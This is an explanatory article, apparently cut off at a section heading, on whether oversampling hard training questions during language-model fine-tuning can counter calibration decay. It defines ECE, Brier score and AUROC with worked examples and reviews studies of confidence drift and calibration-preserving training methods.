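# Oversampling hard training questions to counteract calibration decay during fine-tuning of language models

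## Confidence, calibration and hard questions

Oversampling hard training questions means that the questions a language model gets wrong make up a larger share of its fine-tuning than they do of the dataset. The usual aim is higher accuracy. A newer idea is to use the method to keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy during long fine-tuning runs. Few experiments have tested this use, so much of the case for and against it rests on derivations or on related methods that change the loss, and it matters which of these a result comes from.

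### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on prompts paired with the right answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, write the loss on one question as

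$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\hat{c} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{c}$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct answer probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Each training step takes a batch of questions and shifts the parameters so as to lower the average loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

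*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) describes a typical small case. The base model, Mistral-7B, was fine-tuned on 6,615 multiple-choice questions (such as "What can a flower become?") with their correct answers, and the loss was computed only on the answers. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from 60% to 66%.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning uses the answer key to score the model's answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer key's text.

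### Two kinds of confidence

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. There are two places to look for it.

The first is the token probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues take the probability of the token that carries the decision, $y_d$, given the prompt and whatever the model wrote before it:

$$C = P(y_d \mid x, y_{<d}; \theta).$$

If the model gives option B a probability of 0.7 and every other option less, its answer is B and its confidence is 0.7. When option labels run to several tokens, Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, add up the log-probabilities of each label's tokens and rescale so that the options' probabilities sum to one. For free-form answers, the natural extension is the product of all the token probabilities. That product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero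 and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "61%" or "medium confidence". In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, using its measured accuracy on each type of problem as the training label. They wanted confidence stated in words because token probabilities describe uncertainty about a string. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model is sure of the claim.

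A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree, and good calibration in one does not guarantee it in the other. The loss above acts directly on the probability of the answer tokens. It affects stated confidence only through shared parameters, unless the training data contain statements of confidence. Most of what follows therefore concerns token probabilities.

### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and discrimination

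A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

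With a finite test set nobody can check every value of $p$, so the standard measure sorts answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

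The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest only when the reported probabilities equal the true ones.

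Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer $x^+$ has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one $x^-$, with ties conventionally counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(C(x^+) > C(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\bigl(C(x^+) = C(x^-)\bigr).$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering every confidence by 0.1 doesn't change it.

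Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy in bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.6. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.225. The single error at 0.9 accounts for more than a third of the sum. For the AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10, and the lower confidence in 2. Ties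 count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

If the model's confidence in each of the ten answers is replaced with 0.6, the overall accuracy, all the answers fall into one bin whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. The ECE is then exactly zero, but the confidences are useless for telling good answers from bad ones. A third option is to keep the two groups and set each group's confidence to its observed accuracy.

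| Confidence assigned to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the model gave them | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, the observed accuracies | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

On ECE alone, the constant looks much better than the model. The Brier score ranks the constant last because it reflects both calibration and how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Miscalibration adds 0.025 to the model's Brier score (0.225 instead of 0.200), while failing to distinguish between the two groups adds 0.040 to the constant's.

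Something close to this happens with real models. On one of their two test sets, Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with a constant fitted on the training problems. The constant had less than half the binned calibration error (8.5 against 19.0, in percentage points), yet the Brier scores were nearly equal, at 15.3 and 15.5. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report ECE but never use it to choose between methods. A remedy for overconfidence that only flattened a model's probabilities could score well on ECE, so any test of hard-question oversampling also needs at least one of the other two measures.

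ECE also depends on the bins. Had all five answers at 0.9 been right, the first bin would be underconfident by 0.1 and the second still overconfident by 0.2, for an ECE of 0.15. Merging the two bins would partly cancel the errors and lower the ECE to 0.05. Li and Wagle use 15 bins, Agnihotri and Kapoor use ten of equal width, and Yaldiz and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so the ECEs in these papers can't be compared directly. The term "calibration" is also used loosely. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can shift sharply from one epoch of fine-tuning to the next, but it measures this with the prediction–rejection ratio, which depends on ranking, so in the terms used here the finding is about discrimination.

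### Three meanings of "hard"

The simplest definition calls a training question hard if the model answers it incorrectly. But when the model samples its answers at random, one wrong answer can be bad luck, so Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*. They turn each training example into a multiple-choice question, run the fine-tuned model on it five times, and count the example as unlearned if the share of correct runs is below 0.2, which means that all five runs were wrong. By this test, an average of 15.3% of training examples across ten datasets remained unlearned after ordinary fine-tuning had converged, so there are usually hard questions left to repeat even late in training.

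A second definition uses the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Loss is continuous, so researchers must choose a cut-off above which a question counts as hard. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which studies training on human preferences rather than on questions with answers, ranks examples by their loss and labels the top 36.3% difficult for a 3-billion-parameter model but only the top 18.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The loss can also come from a model other than the one being trained. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) groups examples by how their loss changes while Pythia-70M, a very small model, is trained, and uses these groups to decide what to upsample when fine-tuning larger models.

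Under the third definition, a question is hard if the model answers it incorrectly with confidence above some threshold, say 0.8. The model's confidence is most clearly unwarranted on these questions.

The definitions overlap without coinciding. Here are four invented questions with four options each:

| Question | Probability of correct option | Highest probability among wrong options | Answer | Loss |
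|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | right, confidence 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | wrong, confidence 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | wrong, confidence 0.34 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.95 | wrong, confidence 0.95 | 3.91 |

Question 1 has a higher loss than question 2, although the model gets it right. Questions 3 and 4 have the same loss, but the model is close to guessing among the wrong options on question 3 and is confidently wrong only on question 4. Every confidently wrong answer has a high loss, but many high-loss questions involve no overconfidence. If a model puts a probability of more than 0.8 on a wrong option, less than 0.2 remains for the right one, so the loss is above −log 0.2, or about 1.6.

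### Oversampling, loss reweighting and replay

If 100 of 1,000 training questions are hard, they make up 10% of what the model trains on under ordinary sampling. If oversampling raises their share to 30% and the number of training steps stays fixed, each hard question comes up three times as often, and each of the other 900 about 22% less often.

Loss reweighting leaves the draw alone and multiplies the loss instead, by 3 for each hard question and by about 0.78 for each of the others. On average the two amount to the same thing. If $q_i$ is the probability of drawing question $i$ out of $N$ and $\ell_i$ is its loss, then

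$$\sum_i q_i \nabla \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (N q_i)\, \nabla \ell_i,$$

so sampling with probabilities $q_i$ and weighting with $w_i = N q_i$ have the same expected gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove this for groups of training data in different languages, and the algebra is no different for single questions.

Reweighting and oversampling behave differently in actual training, which uses small batches. Reweighting produces an occasional large step when a batch includes a heavily weighted example, while oversampling produces more frequent steps of normal size. In a translation experiment that paired plentiful Czech data with scarce Romanian, Li and colleagues measured a variance in gradient size between batches of 2.25 for reweighting and 0.62 for oversampling. Oversampling also converged faster but was more prone to overfit the scarce language.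 The experiment tested scarce examples rather than hard ones, so it is unclear whether the difference would be as large for wrongly answered questions. Still, it is reason enough to treat results from reweighted losses as related evidence rather than as tests of oversampling.

Replay means returning earlier training material to later batches, and the replay share is the fraction of a batch or epoch that it fills. Its usual purpose is to prevent forgetting, so a model that moves on to a new task also sees some data from the old one. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, distinguish replay that reuses examples the model has seen from replay that draws fresh examples from the same source. They also state that keeping all the new data and adding a replay share of $\rho$ takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so a share of 20% lengthens training by a quarter.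 Replay of an earlier task selects material because it is old, regardless of how well the model now handles it. When the trainer selects earlier questions because the model gets them wrong, replay becomes a form of oversampling.

### The proposal

Li and Wagle trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one pass over 95,461 examples, with no special treatment of hard ones. Its ECE on an outside benchmark rose from 0.057 to 0.134, and its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. Ordinary training plausibly contributes to this by continuing to raise the probability of answers the model already gets right. To counteract the problem, the proposal is to check periodically which training questions the model gets wrong and repeat those more often than the rest. Each repetition raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers the probability of the wrong ones, most of all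 where the model had put nearly all its probability on a single wrong option. If that correction carries over to similar questions outside the training set, the model's unwarranted confidence on them should fall, and repeating the hard questions throughout training should maintain the correction. Temperature scaling, by contrast, leaves training unchanged and divides the finished model's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) by one fitted number.

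## Checking whether calibration is decaying, and why

Measuring calibration should come before oversampling hard questions, because some runs have no decay to correct. In others, the calibration error fluctuates between checkpoints, so one bad reading can look like a trend.

### What to measure

The trainer first holds out some questions and removes near-copies of them from the training set. The held-out set should keep the natural mix of easy and hard questions even if the training mix changes, because ECE depends on that mix. Suppose a model answers easy questions with confidence 0.95 and gets 95% right, and answers hard ones with confidence 0.6 and gets 40% right. Its ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if 10% of the held-out questions are hard, but 0.10 if half of them are.

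The questions, the ECE bins and the prompt format should stay the same at every checkpoint. The effect of changing the prompt template partway through a run could be mistaken for calibration decay. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and ECE by 13.1%, and wrapping the prompts in the chat template added another 2.74% to ECE.

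Checkpoints should include the model before fine-tuning and be closely spaced early in training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used language models from before fine-tuning, or from only 5 to 15 steps into it, as well-calibrated reference points. Saving checkpoints only at the end of each epoch would have missed them.

At each checkpoint the trainer records mean confidence, accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and plots them against training steps. Mean confidence and accuracy belong on the same axes because ECE has no sign: it is equally high for an overconfident model and an underconfident one. The two lines also put a floor under it,

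$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr|,$$

with equality when every bin errs in the same direction. Two further lines are cheap to add: the loss on the held-out questions, and mean confidence split between right and wrong answers.

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | flat | rises | rises | flat | growing overconfidence, ranking intact |
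| rises | flat | rises | rises | falls | growing overconfidence and worse ranking |
| rises | rises as much | flat | falls | flat or rises | ordinary learning |
| falls | flat | falls | flat or rises | falls | flattened probabilities that only look better calibrated |

Measuring accuracy alone can miss calibration decay. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports one experiment on fine-tuning through a sequence of tasks. Prediction sets built to contain the right answer 90% of the time ended up containing it only 67% of the time, while mean accuracy stayed within five points of its starting value.

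### Telling decay from noise

Part of the noise comes from the choice of held-out questions. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 93%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points. Chance also raises the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, because its true ECE is zero and ECE can't be negative. If such a model is tested on ten bins of 100 questions, each with a true accuracy near 80%, the observed accuracy of a bin will typically differ from the true accuracy by about 0.03, so the measured ECE will be about 0.03 too. To compare two checkpoints, the trainer can resample the held-out questions many times, compute both ECEs on each resample, and look at the spread of the difference.

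The other part comes from the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parameters. Here the remedy is to repeat the run. For each seed $s$, let $d_s$ be the ECE at a late checkpoint minus the ECE at an early one. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the average rise excludes zero only if

$$\bar d \;>\; \frac{4.30}{\sqrt{3}}\,\text{SD}(d_s) \;\approx\; 2.5\,\text{SD}(d_s).$$

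The trainer should choose both checkpoints in advance or select them using a separate set of questions. If the starting checkpoint is chosen because it has the lowest of twenty noisy ECEs, later ECEs will almost always be higher, even if calibration isn't decaying.

How much ECE varies between seeds depends on the training method. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on one set of science questions, ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.172 with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three seeds. A competing calibration method on the same data gave 0.122 with a standard deviation of 0.105, so a single run of that method would have been almost useless as evidence.

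In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, discrimination worsened between the first and last epochs in 110 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, but only two of those changes were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Discrimination also fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. Such large swings, with so few significant changes, are a good reason to distrust a comparison between any single pair of checkpoints.

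### Why confidence outruns accuracy

The mechanism begins with the loss. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and $z$ is its logit, the loss $-\log p$ has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative value means that the next step raises the logit.

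| Probability of correct answer | Loss | Gradient with respect to probability | Gradient with respect to logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.511 | −1.67 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −1.11 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

Once the correct option has a probability of 0.6, the model's answer is already right, since no other option can have a higher probability. Raising that probability further makes the model more confident but no more accurate. The gradient on the logit shrinks by a factor of 40 between the first row and the last, but it never reaches zero. In an idealised case with two options and one adjustable number, training in small steps takes about ten times as long to go from 0.9 to 0.99 as from 0.6 to 0.9. This is one reason to expect calibration decay in long runs.

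This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy (the loss above) is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer probability $p$ on a group of questions that look alike to it, and that answer is right for a share $a$ of them. The average gradient on the preferred answer's logit is $p - a$. It is zero when $p = a$, which is when the model is calibrated on those questions. So the loss corrects overconfidence when the model keeps training on new questions.

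Memorisation removes the correction. After several passes, the model can recognise individual training questions and answers nearly all of them correctly. On the training set $a$ approaches 1, so the loss keeps pushing $p$ towards 1. If the model still gets only 70% of similar held-out questions right, and the higher confidence carries over to them through the shared parameters, it becomes overconfident on them. Accuracy on the training and test questions can also differ without repetition. Li and Wagle's model saw each training example once, but they tested it on an outside benchmark, where a level of confidence suited to the training questions could still be too high.

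Held-out loss is worth plotting for the same reason. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that all the base language models it tested were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, while image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident. The paper attributes this difference to developers of language models usually stopping before held-out loss rises, while developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often train past that point.

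As training proceeds, the model gets more of its training questions right, so a growing share of each batch can only add confidence. These easy questions may not dominate the updates, though. Suppose 900 easy questions have correct-answer probabilities of 0.9 and 100 hard ones have probabilities of 0.3. Cross-entropy pushes up each correct answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so the pushes total 900 × 0.1 = 90 for the easy questions and 100 × 0.7 = 70 for the hard ones. If the easy questions reach 0.99 while the hard ones stay at 0.3, the easy total falls to 9, and the hard tenth of the data supplies nearly 90% of the push. Cross-entropy therefore already concentrates on hard questions without oversampling. These sums may understate the influence of the easy questions, since they could all favour the same change (larger logits overall), while hard questions each need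 a different correction and partly cancel out. This is conjecture and needs testing on real gradients.

### Early checkpoints as uncertainty anchors

Xie and colleagues give the most direct evidence that calibration decays within a run. They trained image classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs they plotted, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late step, while its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. That increase in ECE is about nine times the standard deviation between seeds that they report for fully trained models. Qwen3-8B-Base gained more accuracy (95.3% to 96.7%), and its ECE rose less (0.024 to 0.031).

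They also looked at where the extra confidence came from. They sorted images by how confident an early checkpoint of an image classifier was about them. Confidence on the "certain" images stayed high throughout, while confidence on the "uncertain" ones rose to almost the same level. The memorisation account predicts this pattern, though they show it only for images, not for language.

Their remedy, EUA-Cal, freezes the early model and penalises the current one for moving away from it:

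$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{p}^{\text{early}} \,\|\, \mathbf{p}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{q} \,\|\, \mathbf{p}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty keeps the current predictions $\mathbf{p}$ near the early ones. The second uses another target distribution, $\mathbf{q}$, based on the early model's internal features. For each possible answer, the method averages the features of the training examples with that answer, giving more weight to those on which the early model was confident. It then computes $\mathbf{q}$ from the similarity between a question's features and these averages. Xie and colleagues recommend setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

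They tested the method on SciQ and on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.172 (81.3%) | 0.065 (92.8%) | 0.064 (93.4%) |
| Early anchor, predictions only | 0.075 (81.1%) | 0.027 (91.3%) | 0.042 (93.3%) |
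| Early anchor, features only | 0.078 (81.1%) | 0.047 (91.3%) | 0.024 (93.1%) |
| Late anchor, both penalties | 0.097 (80.1%) | 0.066 (92.9%) | 0.051 (94.3%) |
| Early anchor, both penalties | 0.036 (80.9%) | 0.017 (92.7%) | 0.022 (93.9%) |

The late anchor is a useful control because it had higher validation accuracy than the early one but worse calibration. It helped much less, so the benefit depends on which model the penalties anchor to. On both ARC sets, the best anchor was the model before any fine-tuning. The accuracy losses in the table are small, but they were larger on unfamiliar material. When a model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy was tested on ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal cut ECE from 0.183 to 0.093 but lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6%. For the language models, Xie and colleagues measured calibration with ECE and a version of it that uses equal-sized bins. Without a Brier score or an AUROC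 for right against wrong answers, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better-informed confidence and how much from flattened confidence.

EUA-Cal involves no oversampling, and its success is awkward for the hard-question proposal. With the first penalty alone, the loss on a training question is lowest when the probability of the correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1 + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}}}{1 + \alpha}.$$

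At $\alpha = 0.2$, the target is 0.998 for a question where the early model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.85 where it gave 0.1. The method therefore limits confidence most on the questions that were hard at the start. Oversampling under ordinary cross-entropy keeps the target at 1 for every question and moves the model's confidence towards it faster on the hard ones. If calibration decays because the model loses its early uncertainty about training questions, repeating the uncertain ones could speed up the decay.

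### Known and unknown training questions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present contrary evidence in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They tested whether calibration depends on how much of the training set a model already knows. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled answers repeatedly. They classed a question as "known" if the model's most probable answer was right every time and "unknown" if the model never got it right. They left out all other questions.

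They then built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, raising the share of known questions from none to all in steps of a fifth. Llama3-8B's ECE rose with that share, both on OpenBookQA's test questions and on two other datasets. Replacing only a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones worsened calibration. Accuracy showed no regular pattern. The calibration result also held for three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, for open-ended medical questions, and for training that updated all parameters instead of a small added set.

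The training curves suggest why calibration was worse after training on known questions. With known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. With unknown questions, the two rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers, and its confidence separated the two less well than that of the model trained on unknown questions (AUROC 0.77 against 0.85).

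Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, applies an extra penalty on confidence only to questions the model already knows:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I \cdot \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}.$$

The switch $I$ is 1 when a question's loss is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. As the model changes, the method resets the threshold to the value that best divides right answers from wrong ones on a separate set of questions. This threshold test agreed with the known and unknown labels about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions but only 84% on open-ended ones. The experiments used three existing methods for the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$, including label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct answer to the others.

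| Dataset | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib with label smoothing | Accuracy, ordinary → CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 84.8% → 85.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 81.4% → 81.6% |
| Winogrande, small | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 | 78.0% → 80.1% |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 90.1% → 90.2% |

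Wang and colleagues report an average 57% reduction in ECE for Llama3-8B compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell when they applied the penalty to every question, or to a random selection of the same size, instead of telling the two kinds of question apart. In a separate test, penalising confidence on unknown questions lowered accuracy on other tasks.

This is the closest argument there is for favouring hard questions. It gives good evidence that training on material a model already knows inflates confidence, but weaker evidence for repeating what the model doesn't know. The unknown questions in these training sets were all different, whereas a trainer who oversamples repeats the same hard questions, which become known once the model memorises them. The unknown sets may also look good partly because models learn such material slowly. At step 600, the models trained on them could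 have been further from the stage at which they become overconfident, and longer runs would show whether the advantage lasts.

Wang and colleagues also tried changing the mix in a real dataset by deleting known questions, but this didn't consistently improve calibration. Removing 25% of the known questions improved ECE on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA, though accuracy rose as known data shrank. Deleting that many changes the mix only slightly. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unknown, their share rises from 10% to about 13%, whereas oversampling might raise it to 30%. Unlike oversampling, though, deletion doesn't repeat any questions. Because of the inconsistent results, their method, CogCalib, instead restrains confidence on known questions and leaves the unknown ones at their natural frequency, so its results are no evidence for oversampling.

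### Repeated training and epoch-by-epoch results

An experiment on repetition makes the case for repeating unfamiliar questions look weaker still. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once in the training set, from none to all. After one epoch, ECE on new materials barely changed with that share. After three or five epochs, ECE rose with the share, so repetition harmed calibration most when every training example had a combination that appeared only once.

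The model's success at proposing the right formula followed a similar pattern. Extra epochs helped when one-off examples were rare, but a single epoch worked best when they were common. A one-off example isn't necessarily a hard question, and Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the whole training set, not a chosen part. They also estimated confidence from how often a formula recurred among 16 sampled answers instead of from token probabilities. Even so, the experiment suggests that repetition may remove the calibration benefit that Wang and colleagues found when the model met unknown questions as varied new material.

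*Confident in a Confidence Score* tracked individual test outputs as well as averages, and found that the average log-probability of a model's outputs drifted upwards over the epochs whether or not the outputs improved. This was clearest when Llama 3.1-8B answered questions about short passages. Between the first epoch and the end of training, 51% of its test outputs rose in confidence but fell in quality, while 12% fell in confidence but rose in quality. For BART, a much smaller model, the corresponding figures on the same task were 11% and 3%. This may be partly because confidence also reflects how closely a question resembles the training data. The two had a small but statistically significant association on some datasets.

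### When fine-tuning improves calibration

The drift isn't universal. When Flan-T5, another small model, learned to translate from English to Afrikaans, 80% of its outputs improved in quality but fell in confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared models before and after fine-tuning across 216 combinations, and found that ranking worsened in 112 and improved in 104. Of the significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the better.

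A much stronger counterexample comes from Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They fine-tuned Ministral 3 models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier votes. Training lasted one epoch, on 57,185 cases, and the test readers were all new. For the 8-billion-parameter model every measure improved:

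| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.6% | 75.8% |
| ECE | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.294 | 0.162 |
| AUROC for likes against dislikes | 0.587 | 0.825 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.720 | 0.662 |

Their AUROC measures how well the model separates likes from dislikes, not right answers from wrong ones. The last two rows are closer to discrimination as defined here, and they show the gap in confidence growing from 0.03 to 0.12, which flattening can't explain.

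The derivation above suggests why this run went well. The model started out badly overconfident, so there was a lot to correct. Readers give similar comments both likes and dislikes, so on average training stops raising the model's confidence well before it reaches certainty. With a single pass over the data, the model had little chance to memorise individual votes. But Schwager and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, and a second or third epoch might have undone some of the gain.

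Fine-tuning can also make a model less confident without improving it. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that training on Arabic spread out the probabilities of several models that were already well calibrated, most clearly Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with almost no gain in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model, became more certain and also put more probability on the correct answers. It would have been a mistake to assume that the smaller model had become overconfident and try to lower its confidence, which had already fallen.

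## What oversampling does to the learned probabilities

After finding real calibration decay, a trainer next needs to work out how repeating the hard questions would change the model's probabilities. If the model can't tell certain questions apart, repetition lowers its confidence on them, sometimes too far, by an amount that basic probability gives exactly. If the model memorises every question, repetition may eventually change very little. Fine-tuned language models fall somewhere between these cases.

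### The weighted objective

Let $w_i$ be how many times more often than usual question $i$ comes up. Oversampling then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\bigr],$$

where $x_i$ is the question and $y_i$ its correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every $w_i$ to 1. Multiplying the losses by the same weights gives the same gradient on average.

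The gradients vary around that average by different amounts. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare the two methods for data made up of two groups. Let group $g$ have a natural share $f_g$, a target share $a_g$ and a gradient $G_g$, treated here as a single number, and let $\bar G = \sum_g a_g G_g$. The variance of the gradient from one draw is

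$$\text{sampling: } \sum_g a_g G_g^2 - \bar G^2, \qquad \text{reweighting: } \sum_g \frac{a_g^2}{f_g}\, G_g^2 - \bar G^2.$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 on hard questions and 0.9 on the others. The gradient on the correct answer's logit then has a magnitude of 0.7 for hard questions and 0.1 for the others. If the hard share is raised from 10% to 30%, the variance of this per-question gradient is about 0.08 with sampling and 0.37 with reweighting, nearly five times as much.

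In a one-parameter toy problem, An and colleagues show that this difference can determine where training ends up. The loss has two valleys, at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, one for each group. The second group should count for 60% of the loss, which makes its valley the deeper one, but it supplies only 10% of the data, so reweighting multiplies its loss by 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from that group then multiplies the parameter's distance from $\theta = 1$ by $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$. The parameter lands on the other side of $\theta = 1$, twice as far away, and a few such jumps carry it into the wrong valley. Resampling multiplies the distance by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the parameter settles. The analysis covers plain stochastic gradient descent. Language-model fine-tuning mostly uses Adam, which rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, so the contrast may be weaker with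 Adam.

Repeating a question three times also differs from tripling its loss once, because the model updates between repetitions. Suppose a question has two options, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, and each training step raises that answer's log-odds by one minus its current probability. Three ordinary steps raise the probability to 0.53, while one step with triple weight raises it to 0.62. Such differences can disappear with longer training. In translation experiments by Li and colleagues, oversampling was faster than loss weighting, and its lead grew as the oversampling got stronger, but both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training.

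### Weights that ignore the answer key

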